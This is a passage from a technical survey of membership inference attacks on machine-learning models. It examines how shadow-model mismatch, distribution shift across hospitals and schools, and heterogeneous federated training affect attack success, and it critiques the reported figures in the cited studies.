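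### Early results that favoured the attacker

In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to show that an attacker needs less than Shokri and colleagues had assumed. They used one shadow model and one attack classifier, whose only input was the three highest probabilities in a prediction, in descending order. Sorting discards the class names, so the shadow model can have different classes from the target, or even handle a different kind of data.

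Against a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, this attack had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.95 (recall is another name for the TPR). The original design, with ten shadow models and a hundred attack classifiers, had 0.95 and 0.94. Salem and colleagues then trained the shadow model on a different dataset from the target's:

| Target's data | Shadow model's data | Precision / recall | Precision / recall with matching data |
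|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of faces | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Newsgroup posts | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Newsgroup posts | Shopping histories | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.86 |
| Shopping histories (Google service) | Location check-ins | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.90 / 0.89 |
| Location check-ins (Google service) | Shopping histories | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.89 / 0.86 |

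Salem and colleagues used the shadow model to learn what membership looks like in general rather than to mimic the target. An attacker can't use a model trained on newsgroup posts to estimate how hard a photograph is to classify. The attack transferred between datasets when members and non-members formed separate clusters of probabilities in roughly the same places for both. It failed between handwritten digits and one version of the shopping data, where there were no clear clusters.

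On several datasets, the target model's highest output probability alone also gave an AUC above 0.8, without any shadow model. So the attack worked with mismatched shadow data largely because it hardly needed a shadow model that imitated the target.

In *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, He, Li and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of classifier to run similar tests on larger networks. Attack accuracy against a CIFAR-100 target was 0.960 with shadow data from CIFAR-100 and 0.958 with photographs of 80 kinds of scene. They also gathered about 550 images for each CIFAR-100 class from the web portal Naver. With a shadow model trained on these images, attack accuracy against one target was 0.983, compared with 0.982 for CIFAR-100 shadow data.

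Changing the architecture made little difference either. On photographs of 20 kinds of scene, the attack on a ResNet34 (a 34-layer image network) had an accuracy of 0.954 with a ResNet34 shadow model and 0.947 with a ResNet18 shadow model. The researchers concluded that an attacker needs neither the target's data distribution nor its architecture.

Their targets were very easy to attack, however. Each had trained on only 10,000 images and classified all of them correctly, but average accuracy on new images was 42.5% for the 20 scenes and 32.5% for CIFAR-100. An attacker who flags every image that the CIFAR-100 model classifies correctly would catch all the members and wrongly flag only 32.5% of non-members, which gives an accuracy of 84%. He and colleagues measured 83.8% for this rule, so the shadow model only had to provide the accuracy above that level.

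### Other architectures and training settings at strict thresholds

LiRA depends much more on its shadow models, because it needs a baseline for every record. The paper that introduced it tested the effect of wrong guesses about the target's training procedure, using 64 shadow models on CIFAR-10 and measuring TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The attack was barely weaker when the shadow models were Wide ResNets (ResNets with broader layers) of half the target's width, or when they were trained with the wrong optimiser. A wrong guess about data augmentation, meaning the altered copies of images used in training, weakened it most. The paper also reports attacks on CIFAR-10 models that someone else had trained and published. Against a ResNet-34, the TPR was 5% with matching shadow models and 4% with a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50.

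These mismatches were between closely related architectures. Bertran and colleagues sometimes found larger drops in attack success between architecture families, in a test that paired plain convolutional networks with Wide ResNets of four widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using four shadow models for each attack. LiRA worked well when the shadow models were at least as complex as the target, but its success dropped sharply when they were simpler. Small shadow models could explain this drop if they misjudge how confidently a large target scores records.

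The results are precisions at an FPR of 0.1%, which can make large losses look small. With equal numbers of members and non-members, a drop in precision from 99% to 90% at that FPR means that the attacker finds 0.9% of members instead of 9.9%. Four shadow models also give a noisy baseline even when their architecture matches the target's, so an attacker with 64 or more might see a different drop.

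Salem and colleagues had run into a similar limit. Their attack performed poorly when the shadow model was a different type of classifier from the target, such as a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) used against a neural network. To address this, they trained a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on the same data and pooled the outputs as training examples for the attack classifier. Against a neural network, this attack had a precision of 0.88, compared with 0.86 using a shadow model of the same type as the target. Against a random forest, its precision was 0.94, compared with 1.00. The method assumes that the target's type is among those the attacker trains.

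An attacker who knows the target's architecture may still not know settings such as the learning rate. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues, 2025) isolated this problem using pretrained image networks fine-tuned on a small sensitive dataset. The attacker had data from the same distribution as the target's training data. When the attacker chose settings that gave the shadow models a similar distribution of losses to the target's, LiRA was almost as strong as it was with the target's true settings. It was much weaker when the attacker chose the settings that made the shadow models most accurate.

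Two models can therefore be equally accurate and still score individual records differently. Salem and colleagues had found their attack much less sensitive to such settings, but it used no per-record baseline that a mismatched shadow model could distort. On shopping data, halving the shadow model's batch size, hidden units and regularisation lowered the attack's precision from 0.89 to 0.86, and doubling them lowered it to 0.82.

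### Following a record's loss through training

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory*, looked for a signal that would distinguish members from non-members when both have equally low losses. They noticed that non-members with a low loss are mostly easy records, which a model gets right early in training. Members include harder records that the model learned gradually. The history of a record's loss during training can therefore help distinguish the two groups.

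An attacker with black-box access sees only the finished target and has to reconstruct this history. The attack does so by knowledge distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce another model's predictions:

1. The attacker splits the auxiliary data and trains one shadow model on the first part.
2. On the second part, the attacker distils the target into a new model and saves a copy after each pass over the data. The attacker does the same with the shadow model.
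3. For each record, the attacker lists its loss on every saved copy, followed by its loss on the original model.
4. An attack classifier learns from the shadow model's lists, where membership is known, and then judges the target's.

The main tests used CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10's ten classes. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 5.3% of members, compared with 5.0% for LiRA with 256 shadow models and 0.6% for the best of five attacks that used at most one shadow model.

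The attack worked best when the shadow and distilled models had the target's architecture, and nearly as well when their architectures came from a related family. Unrelated architectures weakened it, but it still beat the five simpler attacks even when those used matching architectures. Liu and colleagues suggest that it still works with different architectures because the attacker distils the target and shadow models into the same architecture, which keeps their loss histories comparable.

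Another of their experiments shows how much this comparability matters. Because the attacker trains the shadow model, they could use that model's real loss history instead of a distilled one. Doing this cut the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 5.3% to 2.8%, although the shadow model's data and architecture still matched the target's. Accuracy fell only from 0.730 to 0.693.

### CIFAR-10 images against ImageNet images

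CINIC-10 is also convenient for testing data shift. Its two parts have the same ten classes but images from different sources, so an experimenter can produce feature skew without label skew.

LiRA's original evaluation tested the attack with shadow data from a different distribution. The target was trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacker trained 128 shadow models on the ImageNet part. This mismatch lowered the TPR at strict thresholds but, surprisingly, raised the AUC a great deal. The researchers did not explain this. Results did not change when the attacker's data came from the right distribution but shared no records with the target's training set, so the lack of shared records did not cause the effect.

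A test set with non-members from both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet parts of CINIC-10 could produce this combination. Shadow models trained on ImageNet photographs would tend to underestimate the target's confidence on all CIFAR-10 images. ImageNet non-members would then score low, which raises the AUC, while CIFAR-10 non-members would score high and could be mistaken for members even at a strict threshold. If all the non-members came from CIFAR-10, the higher AUC needs another explanation.

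Liu and colleagues used the same shift, again with a CIFAR-10 target and an attacker who had only ImageNet photographs. The shift weakened the loss-trajectory attack for most of the architectures they tried. It affects this attack twice, because the attacker uses the ImageNet photographs both to train the shadow model and to distil the target.

The most damaging result for attackers comes from a more recent paper. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reversed the direction, training the shadow models on the CIFAR-10 part and the targets on the ImageNet part. The attacker had 30,000 auxiliary images. The target had 15,000 members, and the test used another 15,000 images as non-members.

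The reference attack in this comparison scores a record by the share of reference models that give it a lower probability than the target does. The combined attacks pool six runs of each of the four individual attacks. Depending on the version, a record counts as a member if at least one of the four methods flags it in any run, in most runs or in all runs. In the table, "mixed" means the target and shadow data both came from a shuffled mixture of the two parts, and "shifted" means they came from different parts.

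| Attack | AUC, mixed | AUC, shifted | Accuracy, mixed | Accuracy, shifted | TPR at 0.1% FPR, mixed | TPR at 0.1% FPR, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss trajectory | 0.673 | 0.501 | 61.9% | 50.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Reference attack | 0.615 | 0.506 | 60.5% | 50.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| LiRA | 0.601 | 0.505 | 57.8% | 50.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Difficulty calibration | 0.623 | 0.499 | 59.3% | 50.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
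| Combined, any run | 0.898 | 0.781 | 83.4% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Combined, most runs | 0.865 | 0.775 | 80.0% | 70.8% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Combined, all runs | 0.807 | 0.796 | 74.0% | 73.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

All four individual attacks fell to the level of guessing on every metric. But besides introducing a mismatch between shadow and target data, the shifted case also changed the target's training set from images from both sources to ImageNet images alone. Without an attack on the shifted target using ImageNet shadow models, we can't tell how much of the fall came from the mismatch.

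The size of the drop is also hard to explain by a poor reference alone. If the difficulty-calibration scores are normally distributed and the mismatch only added noise to them, the noise would have had to widen their spread more than twentyfold to lower the AUC from 0.623 to a value compatible with 0.499.

The combined attacks still had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 on the shifted target. This is possible in principle, because two scores can each fail to rank members above non-members and still separate them when combined. But the gain is surprisingly large, and Wang and colleagues used the true memberships to set the threshold for each run, which a real attacker can't do. If the result holds up, the target leaked membership information that none of the four attacks could extract alone.

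At least one attack is designed to withstand this kind of shift. In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024) introduced the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), which compares a record with other records from the population as well as with reference models. They report that RMIA performs very well with a single reference model or when the data distribution changes, while earlier attacks do little better than guessing. According to Pradhan and colleagues, RMIA and LiRA perform equally well when the attacker can train many shadow models. Wang and colleagues did not test RMIA, so their results do not show whether it would have worked under the shift that made LiRA fail.

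### Do metrics, overfitting or attack types explain the disagreement?

Part of the disagreement comes from the metric. In Salem and colleagues' best results, a precision and recall of 0.95 on equal numbers of members and non-members mean that the attack flags 5% of non-members. These figures don't show how many members the attack would identify if it could flag only 0.1% of non-members. The metric is the only factor that some studies isolate, by scoring the same attack in several ways. Replacing the distilled history with the real one in Liu and colleagues' attack nearly halved the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% but lowered accuracy by less than four points. In LiRA's original test of shifted data, the TPR and the AUC moved in opposite directions.

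But the metric can't be the whole explanation, because LiRA lost only one percentage point at a strict threshold when the attacker used the wrong ResNet, and in Wang and colleagues' test, accuracy and AUC collapsed along with the TPR.

Overfitting is a plausible second factor. The gap between training and test accuracy was 78 percentage points for Salem and colleagues' CIFAR-100 model, an average of 67.5 points for He and colleagues' CIFAR-100 models, and 20 points for Wang and colleagues' mixed CINIC-10 target. When the gap is around 70 points, almost any sensible rule will find members, so a poor imitation of the target does little harm. The attacker has to rely on smaller differences when the gap is only 20 points, and an error in the baseline can easily hide them.

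None of these studies tests this explanation, because none varies overfitting and mismatch together. Liu and colleagues varied overfitting with matching shadow models. As they increased the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 images, the gap shrank from 34 to 21 points and the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 5.3% to 2.8%. The TPR did not fall steadily and was 2.1% at 25,000 images. TPRs at this FPR are noisy because it allows only ten false alarms among 10,000 non-members.

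The third candidate explanation is the type of attack. The reassuring results from Salem's and He's groups come from classifiers that learn one general pattern from sorted probabilities. The losses reported by Bertran and colleagues come from LiRA, which needs a correct baseline for each record. This fits the argument that errors do the most harm when they differ between records, but the studies also differ in their targets and metrics.

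Wang and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of attack type, because they ran four attacks on the same shifted target. All four failed, including the loss-trajectory attack, which uses a learned classifier instead of per-record baselines. This is evidence against the simple view that classifiers are robust and baselines are fragile. However, all four attacks compare the target with models trained on the wrong images, and the results for the shifted target omit the low-loss attack, which ranks records without any shadow model. Its score would have helped show whether the four attacks failed because of the mismatch, which a score above 0.50 would make likely, or because the target leaked little.

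Settling the question would take a single experiment that tests every combination of target overfitting (strong or weak), shadow data (matching or mismatched) and the two attack types, and reports both average and strict metrics.

### What single-model tests leave out

In these experiments, a record is either in the target's training set or not. In a federation, the record may instead belong to another client. The shared model has then trained on it, so it may get a high membership score even though the target client never held it. For an attacker who wants to know which hospital treated a patient, this is a false positive, and no single-model test measures how often it happens.

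The experiments also barely test label skew. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the subset of CINIC-10 that Wang and colleagues used contain equal or nearly equal numbers of images per class. Salem and colleagues attacked across datasets with entirely different classes, but none of the experiments kept the classes the same and varied only their proportions, as a Dirichlet split does. Most of the experiments also used training sets of the same size for the target and shadow models, so they provide little evidence about quantity skew.

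The failures also do not carry over directly to federated learning, because the attackers in these tests saw only a finished model's predictions. A federated server has access to much more, including other clients' models, which may be better references than any model the attacker could train on outside data.

The ten classes keep their meaning between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, and only the source of the images changes, whereas real clients probably differ in several ways at once.

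## Experiments on data from different hospitals and schools

Two small public datasets are already divided between real institutions, so researchers can test attacks on differences they did not design. The Heart dataset contains 920 patient records from four hospitals, and the task is to predict whether a patient has heart disease. The Students dataset contains 649 records from two Portuguese secondary schools, and the task is to predict whether a student passes a course.

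| Dataset | Institution | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | Cleveland | 303 |
| Heart | Hungary | 294 |
| Heart | Long Beach | 200 |
| Heart | Switzerland | 123 |
| Students | Gabriel Pereira | 423 |
| Students | Mousinho da Silveira | 226 |

Two studies of these datasets reached different results. In *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) trained models on one institution's records and took the non-members from the others. Ordinary attacks did much better in this setup than on shuffled data. In *Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in heterogeneous-data setups*, van Dartel, Damie and Hahn (2025) trained the target on one institution's records and gave the attacker another's, and their attack did no better than guessing. They traced the difference between the two studies to the choice of non-members.

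### Measuring how much two institutions differ

Label skew is easy to measure, but it can miss a lot. Two cancer datasets, one from Asia and one from Europe, could contain the same share of cancer cases and still describe very different patients. van Dartel and colleagues therefore designed a metric for feature skew in tabular data. It compares the attacker's dataset with the target's in four steps:

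1. Separate each dataset by class, for example into patients with and without heart disease.
2. For each class, compute the mean of every feature and the covariances between features.
3. Replace the records with a multivariate Gaussian that has the same means and covariances. Distances between arbitrary distributions with many features take too long to compute, whereas Gaussians have a formula.
4. Compute the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians for each class, and average over the classes.

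With two classes, the metric is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,W_2(T_1, A_1) + W_2(T_2, A_2)\,\right],$$

where $T_c$ and $A_c$ are the target's and the attacker's Gaussians for class $c$. For Gaussians with means $\mu_T, \mu_A$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_T, \Sigma_A$,

$$W_2^2 = \lVert \mu_T - \mu_A \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_T + \Sigma_A - 2\left(\Sigma_T^{1/2}\,\Sigma_A\,\Sigma_T^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

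With a single feature, the squared distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If healthy patients have a mean age of 50 and a standard deviation of 8 at one hospital, and 53 and 12 at another, the distance is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$.

The metric ignores label skew by design, and the Gaussians keep only means and covariances, so it misses any other difference in the shape of the data. It also depends on the features' units unless they are rescaled first. Noise keeps the distance between two random halves of the same dataset above zero, because their means and covariances differ slightly. This noise can be large with small datasets. Humphries and colleagues' version of Heart has 22 features, so there are 253 variances and covariances to estimate per class, and Switzerland has 123 patients in total.

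The published distances for Heart seem implausibly large. The distance between the attacker's hospital and the target's is $1.84 \times 10^{41}$, and even a random split gives $1.14 \times 10^{10}$. A 2-Wasserstein distance can't be much larger than the range of the data, and measurements such as age and cholesterol are in the hundreds at most. Numerical problems with nearly singular covariance matrices or a scaling step that the paper doesn't describe might explain the figures. They support the claim that hospitals differ more than random subsets do, but they don't show how much more.

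### Attacking one institution's model with another's data

For the natural split, one hospital, such as Long Beach, supplied the target's training data and a small set of non-members, and another, such as Switzerland, supplied the attacker's auxiliary data. For the uniform split, van Dartel and colleagues pooled the records from all the institutions and divided them at random. They wrote their own implementation of the white-box attack by Nasr and colleagues and trained it on the auxiliary data. Half of the test records were members, so random guessing would score 50%.

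| Dataset | Attack accuracy, natural split | Attack accuracy, uniform split | Distance between attacker's and target's data, natural split | Distance, uniform split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 50.30% | 57.11% | $2.19 \times 10^{4}$ | $1.97 \times 10^{2}$ |
| Heart | 47.75% | 51.56% | $1.84 \times 10^{41}$ | $1.14 \times 10^{10}$ |

On the Students dataset, the attack did no better than guessing when the attacker had the other school's records, which is consistent with mismatched data making an attack fail. The Heart dataset adds almost no evidence, because the attack was only 1.56 points better than guessing even with matching data.

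Even the Students result has a second possible explanation, which is that the target model trained on one school's records leaked less than the one trained on a mixture of both schools' records. The split changed the target as well as the attacker, and the paper reports no attack on the one-school model with auxiliary data from its own school.

The samples are also small. Long Beach has 200 patients, so a balanced test on that hospital can include at most 100 non-members. The standard error of the accuracy in a single run is then at least 3.5 percentage points, about the size of the gap on Heart. The paper reports averages but not the number of runs or their spread. A test with so few non-members also can't measure the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

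The master's thesis behind the paper, *The effect of data imbalances on membership inference attacks in federated learning* (van Dartel, 2024), also found significantly higher attack accuracy when clients had balanced data. It varied both label skew and feature skew, on synthetic and real data. The result may not hold for every attack, since FedMIA, which uses other clients' models as its reference, gets stronger as label skew grows.

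### Replacing the non-members

An accuracy near 50% surprised van Dartel and colleagues because, as they understood it, Humphries and colleagues had reached up to 90% on the same two datasets. They noticed that their non-members came from the target's hospital, whereas the earlier study had taken them from elsewhere. So they repeated the Heart experiment, replacing a growing share of the non-members with patients from a third hospital that had supplied data to neither the target nor the attacker.

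| Non-members from a third hospital | Attack accuracy | Accuracy on a straight line between the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.75% | 47.75% |
| 25% | 60.71% | 58.62% |
| 50% | 57.78% | 69.49% |
| 75% | 70.24% | 80.36% |
| 100% | 91.23% | 91.23% |

The 90% and 50% accuracies in the paper's abstract both come from heterogeneous setups, in which the attacker and the target have data from different hospitals, so they don't compare homogeneous with heterogeneous data. The 50% setup involves two distributions, because the non-members come from the target's hospital, while the 90% setup involves three. With homogeneous data, the same attack scored 51.56% on Heart.

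The heterogeneity metric cannot explain the rise from 48% to 91%, because the non-members changed and the metric only compares the attacker's data with the target's.

The series does not rise steadily, which gives a rough idea of how noisy the results are. If an attack flags fixed shares of members, of the target hospital's non-members and of outsiders, its accuracy must change in a straight line as outsiders replace the hospital's non-members. The measured accuracy is 12 points below that line at 50% and 10 points below it at 75%. Either chance moved the results by about ten points, or something besides the mix changed between runs. The gaps between natural and uniform splits, 7 points on Students and 4 on Heart, are smaller than these deviations. The 43-point difference between the two ends of the series is much harder to attribute to noise.

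The three-distribution setup also differs from Humphries and colleagues' experiments. They skipped the shadow-model attack on Heart and Students because too few records remained to train shadow models, and instead flagged every record whose loss was below a threshold as a member. They set the threshold either at the average training loss or, in an idealised version, at the best value given the true losses. The attacker had no auxiliary dataset, so there was no mismatch between the attacker's data and the target's. They also plotted advantage (TPR minus FPR) rather than accuracy. In a balanced test, 90% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of 0.8.

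The study includes shadow-model attacks on a larger hospital dataset, the Texas discharge records. The target model was trained on 10,000 patients from one health region, and the non-members were 10,000 patients from the other regions. Half of the attacker's 20,000 auxiliary records came from the target's region and half from elsewhere, so the shadow data partly matched the target's training data. The attack's gain over shuffled data was smaller than on the other datasets. The study is therefore good evidence about non-members from a different population, but it provides little evidence about shadow models trained on data from the wrong population.

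### Recognising the hospital instead of the patient

An attack can score 91% by detecting which hospital a record came from, without detecting anything specific to the individual patient. A model trained on some of a hospital's records usually fits that hospital's other records better than records from elsewhere. If all the non-members come from elsewhere, an attacker can separate them from the members by how well the model fits each record.

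The two ends of the Heart series show how much of the score this could account for. For any fixed attack,

$$\underbrace{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{other}}}_{\text{advantage over outsiders}} = \underbrace{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}_{\text{same}}}_{\text{patient in the training set?}} + \underbrace{\text{FPR}_{\text{same}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{other}}}_{\text{patient of this hospital?}}$$

where $\text{FPR}_{\text{same}}$ is the share of the target hospital's own non-members that the attack flags, and $\text{FPR}_{\text{other}}$ is the share of outsiders. An accuracy of 91.23% means that the left side is 0.825. An accuracy of 47.75% makes the first term on the right −0.045, so the second must be 0.870. On these figures, the attack gets its entire advantage from telling hospitals apart. It flags at least 87% of the target hospital's non-members and at most 13% of outsiders. The calculation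 assumes that the attack flags the same share of members in both tests, which the uneven series makes uncertain, but the assumption would have to be badly wrong to change the picture.

Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, prove a general version of this for the game that Humphries and colleagues proposed. In that game, the challenger picks one of $K$ distributions at random and trains a model on records from it, and any non-member comes from one of the other distributions. The proof introduces an intermediate game that replaces the member with a fresh record from the training distribution. Telling the original game from the intermediate one is ordinary membership inference, and winning the intermediate game amounts to working out which distribution the model was trained on, which is called property inference. The attacker's advantage in the original game is therefore at most the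 sum of the best advantages at these two tasks. They also show that a model can resist either kind of inference but not the other.

A result about differential privacy supports the same reading. Differentially private training adds noise so that replacing one record changes the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small failure probability $\delta$. Humphries and colleagues prove that if members and non-members come from the same distribution, no attack on such a model can have an advantage above

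$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1},$$

which is about 0.46 for $\varepsilon = 1$. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide census records into two groups of dissimilar people, trained on one group and took the non-members from the other. From $\varepsilon = 1$ upwards, the attacks came close to a perfect advantage of 1. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the presence of a person's own record can account for at most 0.46 of that. The rest must come from what the members have in common.

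For a hospital, it matters whether an attack identifies records in the training set or only identifies the hospital's patients. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidates, of whom 200 are patients in the training set, 800 are patients of the same hospital whose records the model never saw, and 9,000 have never been there. An attack flags 90% of the hospital's patients, whether or not they are in the training set, and 5% of everybody else. Of the 1,350 people it flags, 900 are the hospital's patients, so it is fairly good at finding them, but only 180 are in the training set. Among the hospital's patients, a flag gives no information about who is in the training set, because 20% of those flagged are in it, the same share as before the attack.

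Van Dartel, Damie and Hahn suggest calling this a "distribution membership" attack. It tests whether a record belongs to the population the training data came from, whereas ordinary membership inference tests whether the record was in the training data itself.

### Which non-members fit the attacker's question

Nobody had documented a membership inference attack on a deployed model, so researchers had to rely on games. The standard game randomly splits one dataset into members and non-members. Humphries and colleagues took their non-members from elsewhere because, they argue, an organisation in practice trains once, on the data it has. If one of several hospitals in a city trains a model on its own patients, the non-members an attacker encounters may well be patients of the other hospitals. An evaluation that pools all the hospitals' patients and splits them randomly would then underestimate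 the attack.

They also anticipated the objection that the attacker could recognise members without the model. In their game, the model is equally likely to have been trained on any hospital's data, and the attacker does not know which. The attacker therefore cannot infer membership from the record alone, so any success has to come from the model. This is a fair answer for an anonymous model, but a weaker one in a federation, where the server knows which client sent an update and may well know which hospital that client is. An attacker who knows that the target is Long Beach can guess that a typical Long Beach patient is a member without using the model.

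The right choice depends on what the attacker wants to learn:

- **The attacker knows that the patient attends the hospital, but not whether the model trained on their record.** The training set might contain only patients who joined a trial or had a particular diagnosis. Here only non-members from the same hospital make a fair test, and if the trial recruited an unusual group, they should resemble that group too.
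- **The attacker wants to know where the patient was treated.** The candidates might come from an insurer's list covering a whole region. Non-members from other hospitals are then realistic. If the hospital trained on all its patients, identifying the hospital also settles membership, and the patient suffers the same harm however the attacker found out.

The second kind of leak is real, but it needs different remedies. Withdrawing a record does little to protect a patient from this leak, because the other patients' records still make the model fit people like that patient. Limiting the influence of single records does not prevent it either, as the differential privacy result illustrates.

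Many attackers would face a mixture of both kinds of non-member. A single accuracy figure then depends on the proportions of the mixture, which are usually unknown, so it would be more useful to report two false-positive rates, one for the target's own population and one for outsiders. The Heart experiments do not cover outsiders whose records are in another client's training set. Van Dartel, Damie and Hahn used federated learning software but do not say how many clients trained together.

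Non-members from another population can also make an attack look weaker. Humphries and colleagues trained models to predict income from census records. They varied the share of men in the training set, but half of the non-members were always women. Women's incomes were easier to predict in this dataset, so a model trained only on men was more accurate on the non-members than on its training records. As a result, the threshold attack did worse than guessing.

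### Removing the effect of the population

Sometimes an evaluator can only get non-members from a different population, because the model's owner trained on every suitable record. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the problem medical researchers face when patients who took a drug differ from those who did not. The "treatment" is being in the training set, and the differences between populations are a confounder.

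Their correction trains a classifier to estimate, from a record's features alone, the probability $\pi(x)$ that it is a member. Each non-member then gets a weight of $\pi(x)/(1-\pi(x))$. For example, the weight is 4 when $\pi(x) = 0.8$ and 0.25 when $\pi(x) = 0.2$, so the comparison relies mostly on non-members that resemble members.

They tested the correction on CIFAR-10. The members were 90% clean images and 10% noisy ones, and the non-members were 10% clean and 90% noisy. The correction lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.63, close to the 0.65 they got with non-members from the same mixture as the members. They also tested it on a language model fine-tuned on White House press titles from one administration, with another administration's titles as non-members. The AUC fell from above 0.95 to about 0.6, again close to the result with non-members from the same distribution as the members.

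Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, found a similar inflation with a different measure. They estimate a lower bound on a privacy parameter $\mu$. A value of $\mu$ means that telling members from non-members is as hard as telling apart two standard bell curves whose means are $\mu$ apart. For a CIFAR-10 model, the bound was 0.76 with matching non-members and 1.51 when the non-members were images with strongly altered brightness. Their correction predicts the scores matching non-members would have had, then subtracts an allowance for error. The corrected bound was 0.42, which is cautious but no longer exaggerates the leak.

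*FiMMIA* (2025) uses a simpler check that can at least reveal the problem. It trains a classifier to separate members from non-members using only features of the inputs, without the target model. If both groups come from the same population, the classifier's AUC should be about 0.5. Most of the text and image benchmarks it tested failed this check. On Heart, the same check would show how much of the 91% an attacker could achieve without access to the target hospital's model if they knew which hospital it was.

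Weighting may be difficult with hospital data because it needs non-members who resemble the members. Humphries and colleagues removed attributes that trivially identified a record's source, but they also filled missing values with the attribute's average or most common value. If one hospital rarely recorded a test, that repeated value could reveal which records came from that hospital. Few non-members would then resemble members, and those few would receive very large weights, making the corrected estimate unstable.

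## Federations whose clients train models of different sizes

Clients can differ in computing power as well as in data. In plain federated averaging, all clients train the same network, so the weakest device either limits the size of everyone's model or cannot take part. Several schemes avoid this by letting a weak client train a smaller version of the server's model. The attacker's shadow models then have to match a target whose size varies from client to client and whose parameters come partly from averaging with larger models.

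### Cutting a small model out of a large one

Each layer of a network turns a set of input channels into a set of output channels. Its weights form a matrix with one row per output and one column per input (in an image network, each entry is a small filter). Removing channels shrinks the matrix by removing the corresponding rows and columns.

In *HeteroFL* (Diao, Tarokh and Ding, 2020), smaller clients always keep the first channels of a layer. Suppose a layer of the server's model has a 4 × 4 matrix and a small client keeps half of the channels. In every round, that client receives the 2 × 2 block in the upper left corner, trains those four weights on its own records and sends them back. The server averages each weight over the clients that hold it, so all clients contribute to the corner, but only the large ones contribute to the other twelve weights. A client that keeps a share $r$ of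 the channels holds $r^2$ of the layer's weights. It also multiplies the layer's output by $1/r$ during training to keep small and large models on the same scale.

On CIFAR-10, a federation whose clients switched at random between the full model and one with a sixteenth of its channels produced a server model with 90.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 77.1% when all clients used the smaller model and 92.0% when all used the full model.

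An earlier scheme, Federated Dropout, keeps random channels instead. *Expanding the Reach of Federated Learning by Reducing Client Resource Requirements* (Caldas, Konečný and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to save bandwidth and computation. For each client, the server drops a fixed number of randomly chosen channels from each layer, packs the remaining weights into smaller matrices and sends them. When the client returns the weights, the server puts them back in their original places. The original version cuts every client's model to the same size, but a later extension allows different sizes. There are 12,870 ways to keep 8 of 16 channels in one layer, and a network has several layers, so a client almost never trains the same small network twice.

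In both schemes the server cuts each client's model from the full model, so an attacker who runs the server knows the size of the target model and can train shadow models of the same size. A client attacking another client may know only its own model. Caldas and colleagues point out that a client may be unaware of the full model's architecture.

### Nine ways to choose the channels

Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Accuracy Implications of Model Complexity and Integration*, studied how the choice of channels affects membership inference. They first posted the work as *Addressing Membership Inference Attack in Federated Learning with Model Compression* (2023). Their taxonomy has three dimensions:

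- **Grouping.** All small clients may keep the same channels, or they may form several groups with different channels, or each client may have its own set.
- **Dynamics.** The selection may stay fixed throughout training or change every round.
- **Policy.** The channels may form a block, such as the first half of the list, or come from a random draw.

HeteroFL gives all small clients the same block of the server's weights in every round. Federated Dropout draws a new random set of weights for each small client every round. Németh and colleagues added seven other combinations of these choices. One of them divides the small clients into four groups and gives each group a different quarter of the weight matrix, so that together the small clients train all parts of the server's model.

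They expected clients that train the same channels more often to be more accurate and easier to attack. A client that gets a new selection of channels every round starts from weights it has rarely trained together, so less of its earlier training should remain in its current model.

### Three attacks on a mixed federation

The experiments used ten clients and 150 rounds, with one pass over each client's data per round. The server's model was a small convolutional network with 100,000 parameters. Each client trained either this full network or a version with about 30,000 parameters and half the channels in every inner layer. Two, five or eight clients trained the full network.

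Németh and colleagues ran three attacks on each client's model. One ranks records by their loss, another is offline LiRA with 16 shadow models, and the third is the loss-trajectory attack, which reconstructs how a record's loss changed during training. The attacks that need auxiliary data used the records of the other nine clients. A server doesn't have these records, so a real attacker would need all the other clients to collude.

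The attacker also benefited from shadow data that came from practically the same distribution as the target client's data. Németh and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.85, but applied the same shares to every class. Clients therefore held between about 1,000 and 10,000 images, with all classes equally common. In most federated experiments this parameter controls label skew, but here it controlled only dataset size, so the CIFAR results provide no evidence about label skew.

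The table gives results for selected schemes, averaged over clients and three runs. The AUC is also averaged over the three attacks. The mixed federations have two large and eight small clients. FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, is split differently.

| Federation | CIFAR-10: client accuracy | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-100: client accuracy | CIFAR-100: AUC | FEMNIST: client accuracy | FEMNIST: AUC |
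|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
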